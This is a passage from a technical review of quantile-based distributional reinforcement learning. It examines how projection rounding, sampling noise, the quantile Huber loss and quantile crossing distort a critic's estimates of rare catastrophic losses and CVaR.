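$$k_{n+1}=\left\lfloor 0.005\,m+0.995\,k_n+\tfrac12\right\rfloor=k_n+\left\lfloor 0.005\,(m-k_n)+\tfrac12\right\rfloor .$$

With 51 quantiles, the first backup gives 0.255 + 0.5 = 0.755, which rounds down to 0. Each of the remaining 99 backups starts from 0 again and gives the same result, so the critic estimates a return of 0 with certainty at the start of the episode.

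With 200 quantiles, the first backup adds exactly one atom at the catastrophe. The second should add 0.995 of an atom, but rounding makes it a whole one. The correct addition keeps shrinking as the catastrophe becomes more likely, but at the 100th backup it is still 0.505, which also rounds up to 1. After 100 backups, 100 of the critic's 200 atoms are on the catastrophe, so its estimated probability is 50%.

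The inflation does not continue forever. If each backup carries a risk $q$, the count stops rising once $q(m-k)$ falls below one half, which happens when

$$\frac{k}{m}>1-\frac{1}{2mq}.$$

With 200 quantiles and a 0.5% risk of loss at each step, the number of atoms at the loss stops growing at 101, which puts the estimated chance of a loss at 50.5%. In a 500-step episode the estimate is still 50.5%, but the true chance is 91.8%. The critic therefore overstates the risk in episodes of up to about 140 steps and understates it in longer ones.

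These errors can lead an agent to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose an agent with 200 quantiles compares a route with one risky step, where the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and a route with ten risky steps at 0.24% each, for a total chance of 2.4%. The critic gives the first route two atoms at −100 and the second none. It estimates the 5% CVaR correctly as −20 for the first route, but as 0 for the second, where the true value is about −47, so the agent takes the second route. This kind of rounding makes plans look safer when their risk is spread thinly over many steps.

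### What the fixed-point theory guarantees

The usual convergence proof for quantile critics relies on $W_\infty$, the largest gap between two quantile functions. A Bellman backup multiplies this gap by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, and projection cannot increase the gap because it evaluates both quantile functions at the same levels. When $\gamma < 1$, repeating the backup and projection therefore converges to a single fixed point $\eta_m$ from any starting point.

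$W_\infty$ does not depend on how much probability a gap involves. Two distributions that put 0.24% and 0.26% on a return of −100, and the rest on 0, are 100 apart in $W_\infty$. Projection onto 200 quantiles leaves no atom at −100 in the first and one in the second, so the $W_\infty$ distance is still 100. But the distance in $W_1$, which measures the average gap, grows from 0.02 to 0.5. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that a backup followed by projection is not in general a contraction in the Wasserstein distances of finite order.

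The fixed point also need not be the projection of the true distribution. If the 0.5% risk continues forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, and after $t$ safe steps it gives a return of $-100\times0.99^t$. The true quantile at level 1/102 is −99 and the median is about −25. A critic with 51 quantiles could represent this distribution well, because projecting it once changes no quantile by more than about 2.8. But the fixed point has all 51 atoms at 0, because a backup from there puts 0.5% of the probability on −100 and projection removes it. Even a critic that started with the correct quantiles would lose them over repeated backups and projections. At the lowest levels, its error would reach 100, about 36 times the largest error of a single projection.

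The approximation theorem that Cheng and colleagues published in July 2026 limits this error. Write $\omega$ for the largest change in the true quantile function, at any state, between two levels no more than $1/(2m)$ apart. The fixed point is then within $\omega/(1-\gamma)$ of the true distribution in $W_\infty$. In the example with an endless risk, $\omega$ is about 2.9 and the bound about 290, although the returns span a range of only 100. (That example breaks the theorem's assumption of continuous reward densities, but the inequality itself still holds.)

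The theorem's bound is weaker when no outcomes lie between the catastrophe and the ordinary outcome. The quantile function of the delivery robot's ramp jumps from −40 to 10 at a single level. However small the step $1/(2m)$, some pair of levels straddles the jump, so $\omega$ is at least 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound never drops below 5,000. Adding a little noise to the rewards would make the quantile function continuous, as the theorem requires, but it would hardly help in practice. If the noise puts only 0.01% of the probability between the two outcomes, the bound stays at 5,000 or more until the critic has about 5,000 quantiles.

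Even for smooth distributions, the extremes determine how fast the bound shrinks as quantiles are added. Cheng and colleagues show that under their assumptions the density of the return falls to zero at both ends of its range. The quantile function is steepest where the density is lowest, so $\omega$ depends mostly on levels near 0 and 1. For example, if the distribution function rises from the worst return $x_0$ like $(x-x_0)^{10}$, halving the bound eventually takes about 1,000 times as many quantiles.

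### Bellman closedness

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) identified a more general cause of the rounding errors. It calls a set of statistics *Bellman closed* if, in any environment, their values at one state can be computed from the rewards, the discount factor and their values at the next states. The mean is Bellman closed, which is why ordinary critics work. The mean and variance together are also Bellman closed, as are the first $K$ moments. The paper proves that, among finite sets of statistics that are expectations of some function of the return, essentially only moments have this property.

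In general, the quantiles of a state's return can't be computed from the reward and the same quantiles at the next state. For example, suppose one next state has a return of −100 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while another always has a return of 0. Both have a median of 0. Suppose also that each is preceded by a step with a 20% chance of ending in a return of −100. In the first case, the total chance of −100 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the median is −100. In the second, the chance is 0.2, so the median is 0. The added step and the next state's median are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can give both answers.

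A quantile critic gets around the missing information with a guess, treating its $m$ quantiles as $m$ equally likely returns. Rowland and colleagues bounded the resulting error, but only on average over the quantiles. For rewards between −1 and 1, their bound on the average error is

$$\frac{2(5-2\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2\,m}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 quantiles, the bound on the average error is 302, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. More quantiles shrink the average error, and about 60,000 bring the bound down to 1. But the whole error could be in one of the $m$ quantiles, which would then be wrong by $m$ times the average. Because the bound on the average is proportional to $1/m$, the bound on that quantile's error stays the same however many quantiles the critic has. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the lowest quantile. Rowland and colleagues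 also note that estimating all the statistics in such a set accurately at once is generally impossible.

In one small environment, missing tails lead even a risk-neutral agent to the wrong action. One action leads to an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1. The other leads to 1.85 minus such a reward, with mean 0.85. The first owes much of its value to rare large gains, and the second has rare large losses. Approximating each distribution with three quantiles cuts off these tails and gives estimated means of 0.89 and 0.96, so the agent prefers the action with the rare losses.

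Practical versions of QR-DQN often add another distortion by replacing the quantile loss with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors, because it trains more stably. The minimizers of this loss are not quantiles, but the algorithm still treats them as sample returns. On a chain of 15 states, Rowland and colleagues greatly reduced the error by constructing a set of returns consistent with the learned values and bootstrapping from that set. When they instead treated the minimizers of a fully quadratic loss as sample returns, the learned distribution collapsed to a single value.

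The probability of a catastrophe is much easier to learn than the quantiles of the return. The designer can define a second reward that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, so that its expected undiscounted sum is the probability. An ordinary critic with exact backups then gets 39.4% in the example. This works only for catastrophes the designer anticipated.

### When a quantile is not unique

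If a distribution function is flat at the level $\tau_i$, every value along the flat stretch is a valid quantile. Flat stretches are common when accidents are rare, since there may be no returns between the accident and the ordinary outcome. Rowland and colleagues handled this in 2023 with a family of projections, in which a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each state and level selects a point on the stretch. Each choice of $\lambda$ gives a contraction and so has its own fixed point. They proved that QTD converges with probability 1 to the set of these fixed points, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof requires only that rewards have a finite mean, a weaker condition than the usual proofs for ordinary critics require.

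The set can be large. One of their examples has two states, and every transition leads to either state with probability one half. Leaving the first state always gives a reward of 2, leaving the second always gives −1, and the discount factor is 0.5. They trained a critic with a single quantile, the median, and its estimates wandered within a region without settling. The true return from the first state is uniform between 1 and 4, so its unique median is 2.5, yet every value from 1 to 4 is a fixed point for some $\lambda$.

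*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) treats this lack of uniqueness as secondary because its error analysis applies to each fixed point separately. That is reasonable when the error bound is small. In the two-state example, however, the bound is 3, as wide as the range of returns, so two training runs could end with very different estimates that both satisfy it.

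### More quantiles

In the 100-step example with $m$ quantiles, each projection changes the probability of the catastrophe by at most $1/(2m)$, and these errors add up to at most $39.4/m$. About 4,000 quantiles therefore guarantee an estimate within one percentage point of the truth. The actual error is often smaller, and 1,000 quantiles give an estimate of 39.1%.

However, the number of quantiles needed depends on the risk per step, not the risk over the whole episode. If each step carries a one-in-a-million risk, the critic needs 500,000 quantiles before even one atom lands on the catastrophe, no matter how long the episode is. Extra quantiles also make the estimate harder to learn. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with well-chosen step sizes, the largest error after $T$ rounds of QTD shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{m/T}$.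 This error is measured from the fixed point $\eta_m$, so if $\eta_m$ has no atom on the catastrophe, more training only brings the critic closer to an estimate that leaves it out.

A fixed grid does not have this problem, because the categorical projection divides probability between atoms without rounding it. With atoms at −100 and 0, a categorical critic gets the 100-step example exactly right. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the grid covers all returns and backups are exact, the error in CVaR at any level is at most the number of steps times the grid spacing.

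### Multi-step targets

An algorithm can also project less often. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ observed rewards before it uses the critic's prediction, so the risk accumulates over $n$ steps before any rounding. With two-step targets, the risk per backup in the example is $1-0.995^2$, or 0.9975%, which is just above the limit for 51 quantiles. The first backup gives 51 × 0.009975 + 0.5 = 1.009, so the projection places one atom on the catastrophe. The second should add 50 × 0.009975 = 0.499 of an atom, which rounds to 0, so the estimate stays at 1/51, or 2.0%.

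Applying the same recursion to longer targets gives these estimates of the true 39.4%:

| Steps per target | 51 quantiles | 200 quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 49.0% | 39.5% |
| 5 | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 39.5% |

The improvement is not steady. With 51 quantiles, going from two steps to four turns a severe underestimate into an overestimate. At five steps, partly by luck, the critic reaches 20/51, the closest it can get to the true value.

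Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, with multi-step targets, the fixed-point error is at most the error of a single projection divided by $1-\beta$. Here $\beta$ is at most the discount factor $\gamma$ and falls as targets get longer. For plain $n$-step targets from the agent's current policy, $\beta=\gamma^n$, so with $\gamma=0.99$, five-step targets reduce the largest possible amplification from 100 to about 20. In their experiments on ten randomly generated environments with 100 quantiles, the fixed point moved closer to the projection of the true return distribution as targets lengthened.

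Long targets are harder to use with old data, because the actions in them came from an earlier policy. Tang and colleagues found that without a correction, the fixed point lies somewhere between the return distributions of the old policy and the new one. If the old policy was more careful, the critic will understate the new policy's risk. The correction has to reweight the probabilities, not the returns. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take the actions that led to a loss of 100, the target should contain a loss of 100 with half the probability. Multiplying the return by one half, as some methods for ordinary critics do, gives the right mean but the wrong tail, because the target would then contain a loss of 50 with the original probability.

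Their corrected targets also become effectively shorter when the two policies differ a lot, which brings back some of the rounding. Their Atari experiments used only three-step targets. These improved the scores of both C51 and QR-DQN, but they lower the smallest per-step risk that a quantile critic can register by only a factor of about three.

### Sampled levels

IQN draws new quantile levels at random for every update, so it has no smallest level. It sometimes trains on levels below 0.5% and sometimes includes them in its targets. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless lists IQN among the methods that suffer from the lack of Bellman closedness, because each update uses a finite number of quantiles.

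The expected quantile update depends on the target only through the probability that a return falls below the current estimate. IQN's randomly drawn levels get this probability right on average, whereas fixed levels round it the same way every time. An IQN with unlimited capacity and training should therefore arrive at 39.4% in the 100-step example. Rowland and colleagues left the analysis of IQN open in 2019.

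A real IQN has to represent the jump from −100 to 0 with a network that takes the level as an input, and it rarely trains on the levels where the jump first appears. One step before the end of the episode, the catastrophe occupies only the levels up to 0.005. If the algorithm draws eight levels per update, about 4% of updates include one that low. If the network smooths over the jump there, the error carries over into the estimate for the preceding step.

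## Learning extreme quantiles from few samples

A quantile critic with enough levels can represent the 1% quantile of returns, but it must estimate that quantile from data in which only one return in a hundred falls below it. Its lowest outputs are therefore noisy and slow to learn, and the loss function that most quantile critics use also adds bias.

### The update at a low level

Let $z$ be a target return and $\theta$ the current estimate of the quantile at level $\tau$. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) writes the quantile-regression loss as

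$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta)=(z-\theta)\big(\tau-\mathbf 1\{z<\theta\}\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{z<\theta\}$ is 1 if the return lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. The distance to $z$ has weight $\tau$ when $z$ is above the estimate and $1-\tau$ when it is below, and the average loss is smallest at the quantile. A gradient step of size $h$ gives the update of quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) for a single target return:

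$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+h\big(\tau-\mathbf 1\{z<\theta\}\big).$$

At $\tau=0.01$, a return below the estimate lowers it by $0.99h$, and any other return raises it by $0.01h$. One low return therefore lowers the estimate as much as 99 others raise it. Even when the estimate is correct, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 100 returns falls below it.

Dabney and colleagues adopted this loss because its gradient from a single sample is correct on average, unlike that of the Wasserstein distance. Learning can still take a long time. Suppose a critic with 51 quantiles starts with its lowest estimate for the delivery robot's ramp just below 10, and the step size is 0.1. That estimate is for the 0.98% quantile, so each fall lowers it by 0.099 and each safe trip raises it by 0.00098. With one fall in 50 trips, the estimate drops by about 0.051 per 50 trips. The estimate reaches −40 after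 about 49,000 trips and 980 falls, passing through values such as −15 that no trip produces. An optimizer that rescales the steps changes these numbers, but the gradient from one fall is still only about twice as large as the combined gradient from 49 safe trips.

### The size of the sampling error

If a critic could learn from $n$ independent complete returns, the variance of its quantile estimate would be approximately

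$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2},$$

where $f(q_\tau)$ is the density of the return at the true quantile. The numerator comes from chance variation in how many samples fall below the quantile. Dividing by the density turns an error in probability into an error in return, and where the density is low, a small error in probability moves the quantile a long way.

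For a normal distribution, the variance of a quantile estimate is about nine times as large at the 1% level as at the median, so the typical error is about three times as large. With 1,000 returns and a standard deviation of 10, the typical error is 0.4 at the median and 1.2 at the 1% level. Heavy tails widen the gap. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the typical error is about 12 times as large at the 1% level as at the median. For a uniform distribution, which ends abruptly, it is only a fifth as large. The lower tail is hard to estimate when it thins out gradually, as it usually does in return distributions.

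The formula fails where the quantile function jumps, because the density in the gap is zero. Suppose the ramp's chance of a fall is 1%. The lowest level of a 51-quantile critic is 0.98%, so the correct estimate there is −40. But the observed frequency of falls is below 0.98% in 46% of data sets with 1,000 trips and in 27% of those with 100,000. In these data sets, a critic that fits the data exactly estimates 10 at that level. The critic's CVaR at 10% is 10 if its lowest estimate is 10 and about 0.2 if its lowest estimate is −40, while the true value is 5.

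### What bootstrapped targets change

A critic that bootstraps can estimate the probability of a very low return without observing a whole episode that produces it. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and each gives a reward of −1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The worst return, −10, has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and there is a 91% chance that it never occurs in 100 episodes. But those episodes include 100 transitions at each step, which is enough to estimate each one-half probability with a standard error of 0.05. Multiplying the ten estimates gives the probability of the worst return with a relative standard error of about 32%, compared with about 320% from counting complete episodes.

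So bootstrapping can predict a disaster that the agent has never experienced, if the disaster is made up of ordinary setbacks that the agent has experienced. This only works if the state includes whatever links the setbacks. If a hidden fault makes several of them happen together, multiplying their probabilities can badly understate the risk. Bootstrapping also doesn't help predict an accident that happens in a single step, like the fall from the ramp.

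The cost is that errors at one state carry over to the states before it. In their July 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues describe both effects with a single formula. For a critic whose table of quantiles $\theta_m$ solves the projected Bellman equation, they show that the estimate from $n$ samples of each state and action has a covariance of approximately

$$\frac1n\,G_m^{-1}\,\Sigma_m\,G_m^{-\top}.$$

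The matrix $\Sigma_m$ contains the sampling noise. Each transition produces $m$ target returns, which may lie on both sides of a given quantile, so the noise from one transition at level $\tau$ is at most $\tau(1-\tau)$. The matrix $G_m$ contains the density of the targets at each quantile, and terms for how a change in the next state's quantiles moves the current ones. Without those terms, the formula reduces to the simple one, with $\tau(1-\tau)$ as an upper limit on the noise.

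The effect of the extra terms is easiest to see with one state that always leads back to itself and a critic with one quantile. The critic's estimate is then the median reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so any error in the median reward is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

### Does adding quantiles make the tail noisier?

Adding quantiles puts the lowest level closer to zero, where data are scarcer. Under the assumptions of Cheng and colleagues, the density at a quantile is at least some constant $c$ times $\tau(1-\tau)$. Putting this into the simple variance formula gives

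$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\lesssim\frac{1}{n\,c^2\,\tau(1-\tau)}.$$

At the lowest level, $\tau=1/(2m)$, the right-hand side is about $2m/(nc^2)$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. Their theorem on the worst quantile of a bootstrapping critic has the same order, up to a logarithm. Going from 50 quantiles to 200 without more data doubles this bound.

In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang then asked whether the factor $\sqrt m$ is real or just a product of the proof, and found that the answer depends on the rewards. If the reward density stays above some positive value over its whole range, the worst quantile's error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ for every $m$ at once. Bootstrapping in this case resembles sampling directly from a uniform distribution, whose extreme quantiles are easy to estimate.

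If the reward density falls to zero at the ends of its range, the answer also depends on how one averages the error over the quantiles. In the Wasserstein distance $W_p$, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ for }p\le2,\qquad\qquad \frac{m^{1/2-1/p}}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ for }p>2.$$

The error in a single quantile explains the exponent. If only the lowest of $m$ quantiles is wrong, by $\sqrt{m/n}$, then because it carries probability $1/m$, it contributes that error times $m^{-1/p}$ to $W_p$. The factors of $\sqrt m$ cancel when $p=2$, but $\sqrt m$ remains when $p=\infty$, because the distance then equals the largest error.

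Cheng and Zhang also constructed a two-state environment in which this growth is unavoidable. Its reward density is extremely small on infinitely many stretches near the boundary. For certain values of $m$, the lowest quantile falls in one of these stretches, and its variance grows almost in proportion to $m$. For those values, no estimator can do substantially better in the worst case over environments very close to this one.

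By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most $W_2/\sqrt\alpha$. With $\alpha$ fixed, the sampling error is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ however many quantiles the critic has. An agent that uses CVaR at 5% can have a fine grid of levels without adding noise, but if an agent uses only its lowest quantile, its error may grow by the full factor of $\sqrt m$.

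These theorems assume a simulator that supplies $n$ independent samples of every state and action. Their constants also depend on the environment, so the theorems describe how errors grow but do not give the number of samples a particular task needs.

### Slow correction in online learning

In their finite-sample analysis of QTD, Cheng and colleagues show that with a constant step size $h$, the influence of the starting values decays exponentially until the error reaches a noise floor of order $\sqrt h$. In their bound, the time this takes is proportional to $m/(h(1-\gamma))$, where $m$ is the number of quantiles, but the noise floor hardly depends on $m$.

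The reason is that an extreme quantile has a weaker pull towards its target but also less noise. Near the true quantile, and with fixed targets, the average update corrects a fraction $hf(q_\tau)$ of the error, and the long-run variance is about

$$\frac{h\,\tau(1-\tau)}{2f(q_\tau)}.$$

For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a step size of 0.01, an error in the median estimate halves in about 170 updates, and the estimate then fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.056. An error in the 1% quantile estimate takes about 2,600 updates to halve, but that estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of only 0.043. The 1% estimate can therefore look more stable than the median estimate while it is still far from its target, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that the tail has converged.

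A critic that starts out too pessimistic about rare losses also takes longer to correct than one that starts out too optimistic by the same amount. If the 1% estimate is half a standard deviation too high, 3.4% of returns fall below it, and it moves down by an average of $0.024h$ per sample. If it is half a standard deviation too low, it moves up by an average of only $0.008h$, because the average upward move can never exceed $0.01h$.

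Decreasing step sizes remove the noise floor. To reach an error of order $\sqrt{m/T}$ after $T$ rounds, Cheng and colleagues use steps of the form $c/(t+t_0)$, where $c$ must be at least a constant multiple of $m/(1-\gamma)$. This constant depends on the density of the returns, which the designer does not know beforehand.

### Confidence intervals around the fixed point

*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the critic's quantiles while the critic is learning. It also constructs them for weighted sums of quantiles, including CVaR at level $k/m$, which is the average of the lowest $k$ quantiles.

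The first method averages the QTD estimates over the whole run and measures how much the running average moved. The ratio of the error to this movement has a known limiting distribution, which gives the width of the confidence interval. The method therefore avoids estimating the density in the tail, the hardest part of the simple variance formula. The interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but its coverage is exact only in the limit, and only if the stopping time is fixed in advance rather than chosen by watching the interval until it looks favourable.

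The second method allows this kind of monitoring. For each candidate set of quantiles, it simulates bets on how often target returns fall below them. At the fixed point the bets are fair, so the winnings rarely grow large. A 95% interval keeps every candidate whose combined winnings stay below 40 times the initial stake. With at least 95% probability, these intervals contain the right value throughout training. They are only slightly wider in the long run, shrinking like $\sqrt{\log\log T/T}$. The method must search over the quantiles of all states together, which takes a lot of computation even in a small environment.

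Both kinds of interval are for $\theta_m$, the fixed point of the projected Bellman equation, and not for the true quantile, which can be very far from it. In the earlier example, there is no time limit, and every step carries a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. A 51-quantile critic's fixed point then has all its atoms at 0, although the true quantile at the lowest level is −99. More data would only narrow the interval around 0. (The theorems need rewards with a density, but adding a little smooth noise would provide one and hardly move the fixed point.) Widening the interval by the known bound on the projection error doesn't help, because in this example the bound is larger than the whole range of possible returns.

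Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, avoid the problem by leaving out the projection. After each transition, their algorithm mixes a small share of the shifted next-state distribution into the current one and keeps every atom. They measure uncertainty with a form of bootstrap, running further copies of the algorithm on the same transitions with each step size multiplied at random by 0 or 2. For a fixed policy with a table of states, the spread of the copies gives valid confidence intervals for the true CVaR and, under further conditions, for the true quantiles. Keeping every atom can take a lot of memory. With continuous rewards and a single state, each update can double the number of atoms, so there could be more than a billion after 30 updates.

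Even these intervals do not account for an event that is missing from the data. If 100 trips over the ramp include no fall, every copy learns from the same 100 safe trips. Apart from traces of their starting values, the copies all estimate the CVaR at 10%, the average return of the worst tenth of trips, as 10. The interval has almost no width, yet 100 safe trips in a row are compatible with a fall probability of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence. Someone who knew that a fall gives a return of −40 could conclude that the CVaR at 10% might be as low as −5. The size of a loss that has never happened cannot be estimated from the data alone without an assumption about the shape of the tail.

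### The quantile Huber loss

Dabney and colleagues thought that the plain quantile loss might hold back neural networks, because its gradient keeps the same size however small the error becomes. The *quantile Huber loss*, which practical versions of QR-DQN often use instead, is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $\kappa$ and linear beyond it. With $u=z-\theta$, and scaled so that the linear part has the same slope as the plain loss, it is

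$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf 1\{u<0\}\big|\times\begin{cases}u^2/(2\kappa)&\text{if }|u|\le\kappa,\\[2pt]|u|-\kappa/2&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Many algorithms simply set the threshold to 1. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, keeps it there in all its experiments.

Within the quadratic zone, distance matters as well as frequency. The few returns below a low quantile are usually close to it, so they pull weakly, while the many returns above it include distant ones that pull hard. The estimate therefore moves towards the middle of the distribution. Suppose returns are uniform between 0 and 1, so that the 1% quantile is 0.01. With $\kappa=1$, every error lies in the quadratic zone, and the minimum satisfies

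$$0.01\,\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{2}=0.99\,\frac{\theta^2}{2},$$

which gives $\theta\approx0.091$. The output labelled 1% is really the 9.1% quantile. At the other end, the 99% output is 0.909 instead of 0.99.

The bias depends on the scale of the rewards. On the ramp with a 2% chance of a fall, the true 1% quantile is −40. With $\kappa=1$ the loss gives −39.5, a negligible error. If the designer divides all rewards by 50, perhaps to make training more stable, the two possible returns are only 1 apart. The same loss then gives −0.47, which is still only −23.4 when converted back to the original scale.

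A rare fall can also push the estimate below the true quantile. If the chance of a fall is 0.5%, the true 1% quantile is 10, but with the rescaled rewards the quantile Huber loss gives −6.6 on the original scale. A fall this rare doesn't affect the true quantile, but the quadratic zone of the loss gives it some weight. The quantile Huber loss can therefore make an agent either less or more cautious than the true quantile would.

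For a fixed target distribution, the minimizer of the loss is at most $\kappa$ from the true quantile. With bootstrapping, the error can build up to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for the usual threshold $\kappa = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A threshold that is small relative to the scale of returns keeps the bias small but reduces the smoothness the loss was meant to provide.

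*A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to choose the Huber threshold $\kappa$ from the data. It treats the predicted and target quantiles as having normal noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and derives a loss from the Wasserstein distance between the two normal distributions. This loss has one parameter, $b=|\sigma_1-\sigma_2|$, which the algorithm estimates during training. The quantile Huber loss with $\kappa=b$ approximately equals this loss.

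The loss raised QR-DQN's median score on 55 Atari games from 193% to 209% of the human level. In a simulated options market, where a trading agent tries to improve the CVaR of its results, the best fixed threshold was about 2 instead of the usual 1, and the estimated $b$ came close to it. Training was also faster, although performance declined towards the end.

These results are about policies, and Malekzadeh and colleagues did not check whether the critic's low quantiles matched the true ones. The new loss is also nearly quadratic around zero, so it has the same kind of bias. For uniform returns between 0 and 1 and $b=1$, minimizing it gives a 1% quantile of 0.089, hardly better than 0.091. A threshold of 2 is further from the plain quantile loss than a threshold of 1, so the setting that trained the best hedging policy probably didn't give the most accurate tail.

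### A critic that reshapes its tail on purpose

The quantile Huber loss distorts the tail as a side effect, whereas *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) does so deliberately. The method trains language models by reinforcement learning when the reward signal is unreliable, for instance because another model supplies it. A quantile critic predicts the distribution of the return from each token onwards. Zhu and colleagues narrow the lower tail of this distribution because they regard much of it as noise in the rewards, and widen the upper tail because they regard it as useful variety.

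The critic's loss starts from a quantile Huber term and adds seven others. Some of these aim at accuracy, such as one that matches the average of the lowest predicted quantiles to the average of the lowest target quantiles. Others act in one direction only. If $\theta$ are the predicted quantiles and $\theta'$ the target quantiles, the term for the lower tail is

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta)-\mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta')\big),$$

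where $\mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}$ is the variance among the lowest quantiles. It penalizes a lower tail that is wider than the target's but never one that is narrower. A matching term penalizes an upper tail that is too narrow, and another penalizes a predicted mean below the target mean.

A one-sided penalty vanishes when prediction and target agree, but it can still penalize a critic whose quantiles are correct. This happens because a target computed from one transition is usually narrower than the true distribution, which mixes many possible transitions. Suppose a state leads to a guaranteed return of −40 with probability 0.02 and to a guaranteed return of 10 otherwise. Each target is then a single value, so its lower tail has zero variance. A critic with the correct quantiles has a wide lower tail and incurs the penalty on every transition, including those that end in the loss.

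The main quantile term, as Zhu and colleagues write it, can distort the tail in the opposite direction. It compares each predicted quantile only with the target quantile at the same level, whereas QR-DQN compares it with every target quantile. When the targets rely on the next prediction, this pairing adds up the bad outcomes of successive steps as if they always occurred together. With ten steps that each give a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, the 10% quantile of the total is −4, but the paired comparison with one-step targets gives −10. Targets that rely more on observed rewards reduce this effect.

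DVPO's lower tail can therefore be too narrow or too low, depending on the weights of the terms and how the targets are built, so a CVaR computed from it would not be a straightforward estimate of risk. The method instead averages all quantiles into a single number for updating the language model, so the shape of the tail matters only through its effect on that average.

The experiments measure how well the language model performs. In dialogue tasks with noisy rewards, DVPO reached an average accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 85.2% for PPO, a standard method with an ordinary critic, and 86.3% for the model before this training. PPO did better in two of the five dialogue domains, healthcare and financial services. After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 66.5% on mathematics tests and PPO 63.3%. Narrowing the lower tail may well help against noisy rewards, but these scores do not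 show whether the predicted tail matches the actual returns.

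## Quantile crossing

A return's 5% quantile can never be higher than its 15% quantile, but a quantile critic's outputs for these two levels can be in the wrong order. When this *quantile crossing* occurs in the lower tail, the estimated CVaR depends on whether the agent averages the outputs with the lowest levels or those with the lowest values. Sorting the outputs or redesigning the network corrects the order but does not necessarily make the tail estimates accurate.

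### Why outputs cross

Each quantile level has its own loss, and the total loss does not compare the outputs with each other. This does little harm if the estimates are stored in a table and all train on the same targets. Under QTD with step size $h$, a target between two neighbouring estimates whose levels differ by $1/m$ moves them towards each other by $h(1-1/m)$ in total, so they cross if they were closer together than that. A later target outside the pair moves them back towards the right order, but only by $h/m$. With 51 quantiles and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 510 such targets to undo a crossing of size 1 left over from random starting values. A target between the crossed estimates corrects them much faster, but few targets land in the lower tail.

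A network's quantile estimates can also cross after training has settled, because the network fits many states with the same weights. Suppose a state has a single feature $x$, and the network outputs $-4x$ at the 5% level and $-1-2x$ at the 15% level. At $x=1$ the outputs are −4 and −3, in the right order. At $x=0.2$ they are −0.8 and −1.4, so the 5% estimate is higher than the 15% estimate. If nearly all the training states have $x$ close to 1, the crossing at 0.2 barely affects the total loss.

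Statisticians have known about quantile crossing for decades, and *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) cites work on it from 1982. In reinforcement learning, *Non-crossing quantile regression for deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Wang and Feng, 2020) drew attention to it with QR-DQN agents on Atari games, where crossing was worst early in training. Like later papers on the subject, this one illustrates crossing with plots of individual states and doesn't report how often it happens or how large it is.

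### CVaR by level or by value

Suppose a critic has ten outputs for an action, in order of level:

−2, −6, −9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

CVaR at 20% is the average of the lowest two quantile outputs. Taking the outputs at the two lowest quantile levels gives (−2 − 6)/2 = −4, while sorting the outputs by value first gives (−9 − 6)/2 = −7.5. The mean of all the outputs is 0.4 either way.

If a second action has outputs of −6 and −4 at its two lowest levels and higher outputs at the other levels, its CVaR is −5 whether the agent reads the outputs by level or sorts them first. An agent that reads by level prefers the first action, and one that sorts prefers the second. Reading by level can never give a lower CVaR than sorting, because no two outputs have a lower average than the smallest two. If only the first two outputs cross, CVaR at 20% does not change, because the average includes both.

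IQN's CVaR formula selects outputs by level, so it leaves out a low value that the network has assigned to a level above $\alpha$. For a critic with fixed levels, "average the lowest outputs" can mean the outputs at the lowest levels or those with the lowest values, and code can implement either. The difference between the two CVaR estimates (3.5 in the example) is a simple measure of how much crossing matters for a decision.

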